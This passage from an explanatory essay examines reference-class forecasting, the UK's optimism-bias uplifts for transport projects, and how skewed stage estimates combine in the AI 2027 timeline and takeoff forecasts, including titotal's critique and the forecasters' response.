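This works only if the planner makes the new estimate in the same way as the old ones. A developer who has already switched to PERT would plan the ten tasks at 189 hours. Adding the 33% would give 252 hours, which corrects for the same skew twice. The same problem arises in practice with contingency, a reserve for unforeseen costs. The first British uplifts, from 2004, applied to budgets that already included a standard contingency, but the current ones apply to a base cost with the contingency removed.

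### The British uplifts

In 2003 the UK Treasury told departments to correct for optimism in their estimates, using data from past projects. The Department for Transport hired Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI to produce the figures for transport. In *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, Flyvbjerg (2004) compared the final cost of each of 252 finished projects from Europe and North America with its budget at approval, after adjusting for inflation. He did not have enough data to do the same for durations.

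An uplift is the percentage a planner adds to the budget to reduce the risk of overrun to a chosen level. If 80% of past rail projects overran by 57% or less, an uplift of 57% leaves a 20% chance of overrun.

| Accepted chance of overrun | Roads (172 projects) | Bridges and tunnels (34) | Rail (46) | A £300 million rail budget becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 23% | 40% | £420 million |
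| 40% | 24% | 26% | 45% | £435 million |
| 30% | 27% | 34% | 51% | £453 million |
| 20% | 32% | 55% | 57% | £471 million |
| 10% | 45% | 83% | 68% | £504 million |

(Flyvbjerg's own worked example gives £504 million for a 20% chance of overrun, which is the figure for 10%.)

The uplifts were first used in October 2004, when consultants from the engineering firm Arup applied them to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism. Fewer than 40% of the rail projects in the class had kept their overruns within 25%. The consultants calculated that the promoters needed £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. They thought even these figures were probably low, because the uplifts were meant for projects ready for approval and the tram line was at an earlier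 stage.

*Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which the consultancy Oxford Global Projects prepared for the Department for Transport, replaced the first data set with a much larger one. The new data set also covers schedules, measured from approval to opening. The next table gives its main figures for projects at final approval.

| Overrun | Projects | Trimmed mean | Uplift for an even chance | Uplift for an 80% chance |
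|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail, cost | 355 | 30% | 19% | 60% |
| Rail, schedule | 133 | 28% | 20% | 61% |
| Roads, cost | 977 | 22% | 16% | 47% |
| Roads, schedule | 340 | 20% | 11% | 57% |

A rail line planned to take 60 months would therefore need 72 months for an even chance of opening on time and about 97 for an 80% chance. The two-year gap between those estimates is twice the 12-month correction to the plan, so a planner who gave only the 72-month estimate would leave out most of the information in the records.

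With the larger class, the uplift needed for an even chance of keeping a rail project within budget fell from 40% to 19%, while the uplift needed for an 80% chance hardly changed. The new treatment of contingency cannot explain the fall, because removing a reserve from the estimate increases the measured overrun. The first class, with 46 projects, was probably too small or too unusual to give a reliable median.

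The uplifts for earlier planning stages are less reliable than they look. For rail, roads, bridges, buildings and rolling stock, the 80% cost uplift is exactly 17 percentage points higher at the outline business case than at final approval, and 61 points higher at the first, strategic stage. Overruns in five kinds of project would not differ by identical amounts, so the consultants seem to have added the same adjustment to every class at each stage.

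Uplifts can also repeat the addition error across a group of projects. Flyvbjerg recommended the even-odds (median) uplift for a funder with many projects, since savings on some would pay for overruns on others. But the total cost of many projects approaches the sum of their mean costs, and the mean overrun is higher than the median. A government with a hundred rail schemes of £300 million each would set aside £35.7 billion using the 2020 median uplift, but would need about £39 billion on average, based on the trimmed mean.

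A forecast would need a larger uplift than the trimmed mean overrun. The consultants calculated that mean from projects between the 5th and 95th percentiles, to stop a few extreme cases from producing very large uplifts, but those cases still cost money. For IT projects, their trimmed mean overrun is 42%, compared with 80% in the untrimmed data of Flyvbjerg and colleagues.

### Tests of accuracy

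In the most direct comparison, *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) used 56 construction projects to test reference-class forecasting against two other methods. These were Monte Carlo simulation and earned value management, which estimates the final cost and date from the progress so far. They tried four reference classes, from a whole sector down to a single company, and scored the forecasts by average percentage error. Reference-class forecasting had the smallest errors for both cost and time, and the single-company class gave the most accurate cost forecasts.

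They also found reference-class forecasting the most stable method, but this was almost inevitable because they made one such forecast before each project began and never changed it, while the earned-value forecasts changed with every progress report.

For *Reference Class Forecasting to improve time and cost forecasts*, Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam of Ghent University asked 76 project managers which properties make two projects similar. They then built classes from the six best properties and tested them on 52 real projects. On average, the method improved on managers' own estimates by 4.3 percentage points for time and 2.6 for cost. The gain for time was 2.2 points with one property and 6.9 with five, so closer similarity helped more than a larger class.

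That result is surprising because five properties divide 52 projects into very small groups. Even if each property had only two levels, there would be 32 classes, averaging fewer than two projects each. The researchers called the results preliminary. They also found that including the variance of past errors in the uplift made forecasts worse than no correction, by 6.4 points for time and 4.1 for cost. A planner who wants a forecast that is unlikely to be exceeded should still allow for the spread, but the padded figure is a poor best guess.

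The Department for Transport's 2020 revision reviews other tests, which had mixed results. Bayram and Al-Jibouri calculated uplifts from three quarters of 420 Turkish building projects and used them to forecast the rest. This method did best before the design was finished, but regression did better afterwards. In a study of Saudi infrastructure, a model based on the causes of past overruns did better than uplifts. Walczak and Majchrzak tried uplifts on 65 small projects at a chemical company and concluded that they suit only large, uniform groups of projects.

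The review also counts two studies of British offshore wind farms as evidence for the method. One found that adding 30% to the schedule and 15% to the budget would make the London Array much more likely to finish on time and on budget. Any generous allowance would have that effect, so the finding doesn't show whether the method is accurate.

The method is usually modestly more accurate than an uncorrected estimate early in a project. The reviewers concluded that it outperforms other methods only when the projects are large and similar and the class has enough of them. They found that forecasts were most accurate when forecasters combined the class with a detailed estimate of the project itself. Oxford Global Projects, which wrote the review, also owns the database behind the uplifts, so its general praise for the method deserves less weight than the conditions it reports.

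Evidence from outside project management also supports using past cases to correct forecasts. The review describes a study of 399 political forecasters in which those trained in probabilistic reasoning were more accurate, and using comparison classes contributed most to the gain.

### Which class, and how many cases

Any project belongs to many classes. A tram line in Edinburgh is a rail project, a Scottish public work and a scheme of a particular size, and each class may have a different record of overruns. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that it is not really a problem, because people construct probabilities rather than discover them, so different classes may legitimately give different answers. That may settle the philosophical question, but a planner still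 has to choose one number for the budget.

Statistical tests only partly settle which past projects to group together. The 2020 consultants combined bridges with tunnels because they found no significant difference between them. For road costs, one test found no significant difference between British projects and the rest of the world, but three others found a clear one. The consultants recommended a British class, which has an 80% uplift of 37% instead of 47%. On a £100 million road, that choice lowers the uplift by £10 million.

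A forecaster can also use several reference classes at once. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tests several prompts, one of which asks an AI system to list several reference classes, estimate a probability from each, and average the estimates, giving more weight to classes that are more informative about the case. The weights are a matter of judgement, but a wide spread between the estimates shows that the choice of class matters.

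Small classes are least reliable for extreme outcomes. In 2004 Flyvbjerg thought a class normally needed at least ten projects, and the 2020 consultants put the minimum at twenty. But a class of twenty has a 36% chance of containing no project from the worst 5% of its kind. The 83% uplift for bridges and tunnels in the 2004 table depends on the worst three or four of 34 projects. If overruns follow a power law, as they seem to in IT, the worst overrun so far is a poor guide to how bad future ones could be. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which follows Lovallo and Kahneman's five steps, says that the method may miss unprecedented outcomes and that finding valid data is the hardest part of the work.

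### Changed conditions and "unique" projects

A reference class reflects the period its projects come from. Because transport overruns had not declined in 70 years, Flyvbjerg wanted planners to lower the uplifts only on hard evidence. Some places may have such evidence. In a later note on rail projects, the Department for Transport reported that the uplifts and contingencies then in use gave reasonably accurate estimates, with costs rising only 7% on average between planning stages. Swedish roads and railways finished since 2004 cost on average 4% more than their final approved estimates, so a Swedish planner who used the British uplifts would overestimate costs.

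Uplifts may also change the behaviour they measure. Flyvbjerg accepted that contractors might spend a larger reserve simply because it was there, and wanted tight contracts to prevent this. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries objected that very large allowances distort comparisons between projects and may lead governments to reject good ones, as TransportXtra reported in *Rethink optimism bias, say actuaries* (2017). A rail scheme gets the same uplift whether or not its team estimated carefully.

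Managers often object that their project has no true comparisons. Kahneman and Tversky expected this objection, and wrote that detailed knowledge of a case, or close involvement in it, makes it seem more unusual than it is. Flyvbjerg replied that most such projects are new only to the people running them. A city that has never built a metro can look at the many cities that have. He thought the method helped most in these cases, because a team doing something for the first time is the most prone to optimism. He allowed lower uplifts only for managers with evidence that they estimate better than their predecessors. He also admitted that the right reference class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, so his reply does not cover a project that nobody has attempted.

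### What class does a new technology belong to?

Kahneman and Tversky gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example of a forecast with little or no relevant past data, where the expert has to rely on the case itself. As a partial solution, they suggested comparing a different quantity. The costs of two novel products may have nothing in common, but the percentages by which they exceed their budgets depend on how realistically people plan, which is similar across fields. Lovallo and Kahneman give the example of a chemical company planning an olefin plant with a new process. The company may learn more from other chemical plants that used new processes than from existing olefin plants, because the newness of the process may matter more than the product.

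No commercial fusion plant exists, so the planners of STEP, the British programme to build a prototype, assembled a reference class from other kinds of project. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), it includes fission plants, large scientific facilities such as CERN, space missions and major transport projects. A class like this can supply a percentage to add to a plan. Fusion engineers have such a plan, with a design and a budget, but a forecaster of advanced AI usually has only a list of stages and a guess for each. For that forecaster, the nearest equivalent is a record of earlier forecasts and how far they missed.

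Early forecasts of AI were often much too short. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third placed it 16 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts.

This record cannot supply an uplift. Simon's prediction failed in 1985, but a prediction made the same year as his that named 2060 could not have failed yet. Until an event happens, the only predictions anyone can score are those that were too early, however good or bad forecasters are overall. The size of the overrun is also unknown until then. Milestones that AI has already reached don't have this problem, and recent forecasts of them have often been too late.

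Tom Davidson used a different kind of reference class in a 2021 report for the funder Open Philanthropy. He asked what probability someone should give to artificial general intelligence if they knew little more than when the field began and that it had not yet succeeded. He treated each year of research since 1956 as a trial, and estimated the chance of success in the first year from the record of other ambitious technologies and research goals. Each failed year lowers the chance of success in the next. If the first-year chance is 1/*A* and *n* years have failed, the chance in the next year is 1/(*A* + *n*).

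Davidson's central value for *A* was 300. After 65 failed years, to the end of 2020, this gives a 16/380, or about 4%, chance of success by the end of 2036. Values of *A* from 100 to 1,000, which he also considered reasonable, give chances from 9% down to 1.5%, so the choice of class alone changes the probability sixfold. The probability rose when he counted growth in researchers and computing power instead of calendar years, and his overall estimate was about 8% by 2036.

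The method deliberately ignores how capable AI systems are, so it gave a starting point to be adjusted for that evidence. Forecasts now depend mostly on that evidence. When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, its forecasters' medians for artificial general intelligence were later than 2027. By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown.

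Davidson's formula also has such a heavy tail that its mean is useless. With *A* at 300, the chance that success takes more than *m* further years after 2020 is 364/(364 + *m*). This falls so slowly that the expected waiting time is infinite, although the median is 364 years.

Reference classes are more useful for judging how wide a forecast should be. Kahneman and Tversky reported that when people gave ranges they were 98% sure of, the truth typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time. They suggested that an expert's final range should lie between the expert's first range and the range for the class. Suppose a forecaster is 80% sure that a stage will take between 6 and 18 months, but 80% of comparable stages took between 3 months and 5 years. The forecaster should widen the range, mostly upwards, even if no past stage closely resembles this one. Records of past predictions, including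 the forecaster's own, can serve as the class.

No class of past projects can show how a technology behaves when it speeds up its own development. Forecasters of AI often assume something like this, with each stage producing systems that shorten the next. Past overruns reflect ordinary kinds of dependence between stages, such as a shared team or supplier, but hardly any come from projects where the output of one stage speeds up the next. The first half of a motorway, for example, does not help to design the second. A forecaster who applies a historical uplift to a chain of AI stages is therefore assuming that it will run late in the way that ordinary projects do.

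## How did the AI 2027 forecasts combine their stages?

Two of the research supplements to the AI 2027 scenario forecast a chain of stages. One covers the time until AI can do an AI company's coding, and the other covers the time from there to AI far beyond human ability. The forecasters published their stages, ranges and code, so this is the fullest public case of forecasting a technology by adding up stages. They simulated each chain many times and took the dates from the results, rather than adding best guesses. But their ranges are so wide and skewed that the most likely, median and average totals are years apart, and many readers later confused the most likely total with the median.

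### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder" internally. They defined this as AI that does the coding tasks of AI research thirty times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run thirty times as many copies as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. They built two models, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave more weight to "benchmarks and gaps", which has five steps.

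1. The forecaster estimates when AI will saturate RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Saturation means an average score of 1.5, roughly what the best human could reach in eight hours per task. The best system at the time scored about 0.6. Lifland's 80% interval for the date ran from September 2025 to January 2031.
2. The forecaster estimates the sizes of seven gaps between saturating RE-Bench and being a superhuman coder. The first is a gap in time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes skilled people) that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Each later milestone keeps the earlier requirements and adds a new one, so AI must cross the gaps one after another.
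3. The simulation draws a size for each gap and adds them. It draws them with a correlation of 0.7, because whatever makes one ability hard to reach probably makes the others hard too. The unit is a month of AI progress at the pace of 2024.
4. The simulation shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research along the way.
5. It subtracts a short lead, usually between a week and six months, because companies have better systems internally than the ones they release. It also assumes that progress slows from 2029, when spending on computing power and the number of researchers can no longer grow as fast.

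Lifland calculated the time-horizon gap from how quickly time horizons were doubling and got a median of 18 months, with an 80% interval from 2 to 144 months. He estimated the other six gaps largely by judgement and gave each a lognormal distribution.

### Three totals from the same six ranges

The 80% interval of a lognormal distribution determines the whole distribution. The median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends, and sigma is the logarithm of the ratio of the high end to the low end, divided by 2.56. The mode and mean follow from the formulas for lognormal stages. The last three columns of the next table are calculated from Lifland's published ranges, before any speedup from AI. All figures are in months at the 2024 pace.

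| Gap | What AI must newly manage | 80% interval | Mode | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 0.5 to 18 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 8.0 |
| Feedback loops | Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 0.8 to 45 | 0.5 | 6.0 | 20.7 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that work together | 0.5 to 4 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Specialisation | The actual projects of an AI company | 0.5 to 6 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
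| Cost and speed | Thirty times the speed and thirty times the copies | 1 to 48 | 0.7 | 6.9 | 21.7 |
| Other gaps | Anything the list leaves out | 1 to 30 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 13.2 |
| Sum | | | about 4 | about 25 | about 68 |

The same six ranges add up to four months, two years or more than five and a half years, depending on which number a forecaster takes from each. The feedback loops gap and the cost and speed gap together make up over 60% of the sum of the means, because their high ends are around fifty times their low ends.

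The modes are too low to be anyone's best guess. For four of the six gaps, the mode is below the bottom of the 80% interval. Lifland's mode for the feedback gap is half a month, yet he gave the gap a 90% chance of being larger than 0.8 months. Someone asked for the most likely duration would probably give a number nearer the median. The four-month sum therefore shows how much modes and medians can differ in very skewed forecasts, but few planners would arrive at it.

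The simulation did not simply add the modes or medians of the stages. A rough calculation with the published correlation of 0.7 puts the median total for the six gaps at about 30 months, with an 80% interval from about 6 months to 12 years. That median is only about a fifth above the sum of the individual medians, because the gaps tend to be large or small together.

### How the speedup changes the total

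Lifland and Jurkovic assumed that better algorithms accounted for half of AI progress in 2024 and more computing power for the other half. AI help speeds up only the algorithmic half. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times faster, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 40. At RE-Bench saturation, the median speedup was only about 1.17 times.

Between those two points, the code raised the speedup by the same percentage for each equal share of the gap crossed. Halfway across, algorithms therefore improved about 3.2 times as fast as in 2024. The speedup did not apply to computing power, so overall progress, the average of the two, was about 2.1 times as fast. A gap that would take 100 months to cross at the 2024 pace took about 51 calendar months.

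The speedup depends on the share of the gap that AI has crossed, not on the gap's length. For given speedups, short and long gaps therefore shrink by the same percentage, apart from the slowdown after 2029. The mode, median and mean of the total also shrink by that percentage, so the total stays as skewed as before.

Adding the medians by hand gives an earlier date than the published simulation. If Lifland's range for RE-Bench saturation is a lognormal counted from April 2025, its median is about 19 months. The medians of the seven gaps sum to about 43 months, or 22 calendar months after adjusting for the speedup. Subtracting the median internal lead of about a month gives a superhuman coder in roughly July 2028, while the simulated median was December 2028. The skew and the uncertainty about speedups therefore moved the median by about five months. This is less than the size of the ranges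 might suggest, mainly because of the positive correlation.

The simulation's interval ran from December 2025 to beyond 2050, which was much more informative than any single date. A forecaster should expect an interval this wide when adding gaps that could each take weeks or years.

### From a superhuman coder to superintelligence

The second supplement, by Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, starts from a superhuman coder in March 2027, the month in which one arrives in the scenario. Three stages follow:

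- from the superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, which does the job of the best human researcher but faster and in many copies
- from there to a superintelligent AI researcher, which is vastly better than the best human researcher
- from there to artificial superintelligence, which is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task

For each stage, AI 2027 first estimates how long people would need without AI help or more computing power, then divides by how much AI would speed up the research. If a stage would take people *T* years, and the speedup rises exponentially from *a* at the start to *b* at the end, the calendar time is *T* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*)/ln(*b*/*a*). For the second stage this gives 19 × (1/25 − 1/250)/ln 10, or 0.3 years, which matches the simulated median.

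| Stage | Years for people alone (median and 80% interval) | Speedup from AI, start to end | Simulated median (years) | Time in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder to researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a 15% chance of zero | 5 to 25 | 0.3 | 5 months |
| Researcher to superintelligent researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 | 3 months |
| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 | 1 month |

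The three medians sum to 0.76 years, or about nine months. The simulated median for the whole takeoff is about 1.1 years, from March 2027 to April 2028. Adding the medians therefore gives a takeoff four months shorter than the simulation does. Nearly all of that difference comes from the last stage, because adding the first two medians gives late October 2027 for the superintelligent researcher, and the simulation gave November.

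These stages are much more skewed than the gaps on the way to a superhuman coder because Kokotajlo and Lifland modelled diminishing returns by assuming that each doubling of cumulative research effort brings the same improvement. They assumed that about ten years of effort would have accumulated by the time AI matches a median researcher at the company. If people would then need *y* more years to reach a superhuman AI researcher, the next stage takes (10 + *y*)³/100 − (10 + *y*) years, because it needs twice as many doublings.

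If *y* is 5 years, their median, the next stage takes about 19 years. It takes 2.3 years if *y* is 1 year, and almost 400 if *y* is 25. So multiplying the median by five makes the next stage about twenty times longer, but dividing it by five makes that stage only about eight times shorter. The same kind of formula then uses this result to calculate the length of the last stage, which reaches a million years at the high end. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that figure was probably too high, though they noted that progress could conceivably slow dramatically if nobody added computing power.

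The speedup divides the length of every stage but does not remove the long tail. By the formula above, a million years of work for people alone would still take about 1,700 calendar years. The simulation's 80% interval for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100, although the median was only 13 months after the superhuman coder. (The published upper end for the second stage, 56 years, looks like a slip. The formula gives about six, which also fits the interval for the date of the superintelligent researcher.)

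In the scenario itself, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, nine months after the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they fixed the order and dates of the story first, then kept adjusting their forecasts, so the two came to differ. They added that they found the scenario's dates nearly as plausible as their medians. The stage medians also sum to nine months, which might suggest that the dates came from adding them. The individual stages support Kokotajlo and Lifland's account, though, since the scenario spends five months on the first stage and one on the last, whereas the medians are about four and two.

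The inputs also mattered more than the method of adding them. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave its own estimates for the first two stages, conditional on the earlier milestones. Its medians were 0.55 years and one year, together more than twice Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.6 years.

### Why a scenario set in 2027 when the medians were later?

The first draft of the scenario dates from January 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo's median year for artificial general intelligence was 2027. According to the AI Futures Project, it had been his median since December 2022. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because he found the benchmarks-and-gaps argument convincing. The scenario came out two months later with its dates unchanged, so it placed artificial general intelligence earlier than his new median.

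Kokotajlo later explained that the group had considered moving the story back by about a year but decided against it because the rewrite would have taken a lot of extra work without really changing the implications. He said they would have rewritten it if the modelling had made 2027 look implausible. The group still considered 2027 the most likely year, so the scenario went from showing their median to showing their mode.

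This was possible because a skewed forecast has its peak well before its median. The next table gives both figures for each of Lifland's two models. The other model, time-horizon extension, leaves out the separate gaps and projects the growth of time horizons until they are long enough for a superhuman coder. Lifland revised both models in May 2025.

| Model | Version | Most likely year | Median |
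|---|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon extension | April 2025 | 2026 | August 2027 |
| Time-horizon extension | May 2025 | 2027 | February 2029 |
| Benchmarks and gaps | April 2025 | 2027 | December 2028 |
| Benchmarks and gaps | May 2025 | 2027 and 2028 about equal | March 2030 |

In the benchmarks-and-gaps model, the revision moved the median by 15 months but barely moved the peak, which is the most likely year. If a revision makes slow outcomes slower or more likely, it moves probability from the middle of the forecast to the tail, and the peak can stay where it was. A group that reports only its most likely year can therefore change its forecast substantially without anyone noticing. Conversely, if a group switches from reporting the mode to reporting the median, readers can think the forecast has changed when only the summary statistic has.

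The newspapers that compared the old mode with newer figures made this second mistake. The AI Futures Project named the *Guardian*, the *Independent*, the *Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror*. It added that all four had attributed the default date on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, when it came from Lifland's inputs.

That error matters because the two men disagree. Lifland's median for artificial general intelligence was 2031 when the scenario came out and January 2035 in January 2026. A reader who compared the scenario's 2027 with Lifland's new median would think the forecast had slipped by about seven and a half years, when his median had moved by only about three and a half.

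The group accepted part of the blame because it had not reported its old medians or new modes very prominently. It has since changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default. But it pointed out that it had never been confident that the milestones would come in 2027, though the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied otherwise.

### titotal's critique

The most detailed criticism of the model came from titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist. In June 2025, he went through the code in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* and argued that the model had little empirical support and a questionable structure. The AI Futures Project paid him $500 for finding errors and in December published a long reply, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

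To keep his analysis simple, he ran the model with every input at its median and added the six gaps to get 24.5 months. He did not accuse the group of adding point estimates in this way. He described the medians as where the lognormal distributions peak, which is wrong, as the gap table shows. In a later edit, he noted that the median of a sum of lognormals is larger than the sum of their medians, and urged the group to study how the sampling affected its results.

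The group checked this for the time-horizon model and found that using median inputs hardly changed the date. The change was small because the uncertain quantities in that model mostly multiply. The months needed are the doubling time, which is lognormal, multiplied by the number of doublings, which is roughly normal because it is the logarithm of a lognormal quantity. The median of such a product is slightly below the product of the two medians, so the skew pulls the median date slightly earlier. This does not apply to the chain of gaps, where the simulation adds the terms.

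titotal's main target was the shape of the curve for time horizons. Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth would be faster than exponential even before counting AI's help, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings then take only 4.5/0.1, or 45 months. So the horizon becomes infinite after less than four years whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond.

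The choice of curve has a large effect on the forecast. Lifland thought that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten working years on METR's tasks, which is 16 doublings from 15 minutes. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, as in 2024, they take about 73 months in total. If each is 10% quicker than the last, they take about 37 months. titotal also fitted two three-parameter curves closely to the same eleven data points. By 2030, one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months.

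The AI Futures Project replied that it had justified the curve poorly, but that it should have given faster-than-exponential growth more weight. AI that outdoes people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which exponential growth can't reach in finite time. On the nanosecond example, the group said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, since the doubling time depends on how capable the systems are. That addresses the example but doesn't establish the 10% figure, which the group admits is uncertain. Lifland's own estimates, made without looking at what they implied, suggested that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons.

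The model got the speedup from AI wrong, as titotal argued. He ran it backwards and found it implied that algorithmic progress in 2022 was 0.6 times the 2024 rate, but the forecasters themselves thought AI tools had sped up algorithmic work by only 3% to 30% since 2022. The cause was a coding error. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part of the speedup above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code interpolated the whole speedup, from 1.1 to 8.5. Halfway along, this gave a speedup of 3.06 instead of 1.87.

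The effect is easy to reproduce from the time-horizon model's median requirement of about 60 months of work at the 2024 pace. That work takes about 31 calendar months with the error and about 39 with the intended formula. When the group fixed the error, its full simulation gave a delay of about nine months.

Some of the criticism concerned the stages themselves. titotal pointed out that the group had fitted a curve to RE-Bench scores but used its own judgement of the saturation date in the simulation. The group agreed that its explanation had been unclear, and its replacement model of December 2025 does not use RE-Bench. titotal also objected that nobody can check guesses about the gaps because they concern technology that does not exist yet, which is true of any forecast made this way. Each gap does have a milestone that could in principle be tested, but Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged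 that no benchmark yet existed for doing so.

The two sides also disagree about whether such a model should exist. titotal advised people not to base decisions on it, and to prefer plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The group answered that people have to act on some view of when advanced AI will arrive, and that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. For example, a student deciding whether to go to law school is relying on some estimate of that date, even if they never state it. Both positions are reasonable, and the wide intervals in the supplements fit titotal's advice better than the headline year does.

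### How much did the skew matter?

The next table compares the effects of skewed uncertainty and other modeling decisions on Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder. The first row is the hand calculation above, and the others come from Lifland and Jurkovic, the group's reply and titotal's reading of the simulations.

| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating instead of adding medians | Little change | About 5 months later |
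| Giving ranges to two inputs that had been fixed numbers | 4 months later | 3 months later |
| Correcting the error in the speedup | 9 months later | Not reported separately |
| Modelling diminishing returns to research more fully | 13 months later | 8 months later |
| All the changes of May 2025 | 18 months later | 15 months later |
| Removing the speedup from AI | Not reported separately | About 4 years later |

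The second row is the most direct evidence about skew, because it isolates the effect of replacing a number with a range. In May 2025 Lifland did this for the share of progress that comes from software and for how quickly doubling times shrink, and the two changes together added only three or four months. Each of his estimates came from 5,000 simulated runs, so they are precise to within a month or two at best.

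The nine-month correction and the May changes together moved the median of the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Mistakes in the structure and the code therefore shifted the forecast several times as much as adding medians would have.

Adding the modes of the six gaps would have been a much larger error, giving 4 months instead of a median of 30. After the speedup, the difference is about 13 calendar months, close to the whole effect of the May revision. The forecasters avoided this error by giving ranges and simulating the total.

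The forecasters still had to choose the ranges, and their choices differed even more. The medians of the six gaps sum to about 17 months for Nikola Jurkovic, 25 for Lifland and 62 for FutureSearch's forecasters. With the same method, their median dates for a superhuman coder were 2027, 2028 and 2032. This disagreement was already in the inputs, so no way of combining the stages could have removed it.

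Lifland also adjusted the result by hand. In April 2025, his overall median for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2030, more than a year later than the median from the model he preferred. The AI Futures Project explained that he expected factors missing from the model to delay the date more often than bring it forward. He thought the model's errors were skewed too, and he allowed more time for them than the simulation had added for the skew in its stages.

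## How can a model of AI progress carry skewed uncertainty through to its dates?

A forecaster can carry skewed uncertainty through to dates with Monte Carlo simulation, as the AI 2027 forecasters did for their chain of gaps. The method also works for models without a list of stages. Their dates are skewed too, because the time a process takes is the distance it has to cover divided by its speed. But a simulation omits any delay its builders didn't model, so forecasters usually adjust the results by hand.

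### From ranges to dates

For a chain of stages, the procedure has four steps.

1. Give each stage a low and a high duration, such as its 10th and 90th percentiles, and fit a skewed distribution to them. If comparable stages have overrun by far more than the range allows, widen it. If the stage might never finish, give that outcome a probability as well.
2. List whatever the stages have in common, such as the growth of computing power. Draw each shared quantity once per run and use the same value in every stage it affects.
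3. In each run, start every stage on the date the previous one ended. Where several paths must all finish, take the latest.
4. Record the date of every milestone in every run, and the time between milestones. Then report the most likely year, the median, an early and a late percentile, and the share of runs in which the milestone never arrives.

A forecaster who draws a separate pace for each stage, when one pace applies to the whole project, can underestimate the chance of a long delay. Suppose two stages would take 24 and 12 months at the expected pace, and the real pace is equally likely to be half that, the same or double. If one pace applies to both stages, the total is equally likely to be 18, 36 or 72 months. Drawing a separate pace for each stage gives nine equally likely totals, from 18 to 72 months. Both methods give a median of 36 months and an average of 42, but the chance of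 a 72-month project is 33% with a shared pace and 11% with separate ones.

The fourth step is to report several numbers, because no single number describes a skewed forecast. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in early 2026, Lifland said his median for artificial general intelligence was about 2035, although his most likely year was still around 2028 or 2029.

### Why an uncertain growth rate skews the date

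A forecast based on time horizons can be skewed even though it has no stages to add. The AI 2027 forecasts started from a horizon of 15 minutes. A working month of about 167 hours is 668 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 9.4 times to reach it. In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic gave an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time, which implies about 23 to 84 months to reach a one-month horizon. If the doubling time is lognormal, its median is 4.7 months, and the time to a one-month horizon has a median of about 44 months, a most likely value of about 35 and an average of about 50.

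The 90th percentile is 40 months after the median, but the 10th is only 21 months before it. These percentiles correspond to speeds of 1.3 and 4.8 doublings a year, with a midpoint of 3.1. At the midpoint speed, 9.4 doublings take 37 months. At the fast end they take 13 months less, and at the slow end 48 months more. So symmetric uncertainty about speed still produces a right-skewed forecast of the date.

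A growth slowdown like the one the AI 2027 model assumed from 2029 lengthens the tail because it delays only the runs that are already slow. Suppose progress halves in speed at the start of 2029, 45 months after April 2025. Runs that needed 23 or 44 months finish before then and are unaffected. A run that needed 84 months has 39 months of work left, which now takes 78 months, so it finishes after 123 months. The median doesn't change, but the 90th percentile moves more than three years later. When a reader asked about the uncertainty in its forecasts, the AI Futures Project gave this slowdown as one reason for their skew.

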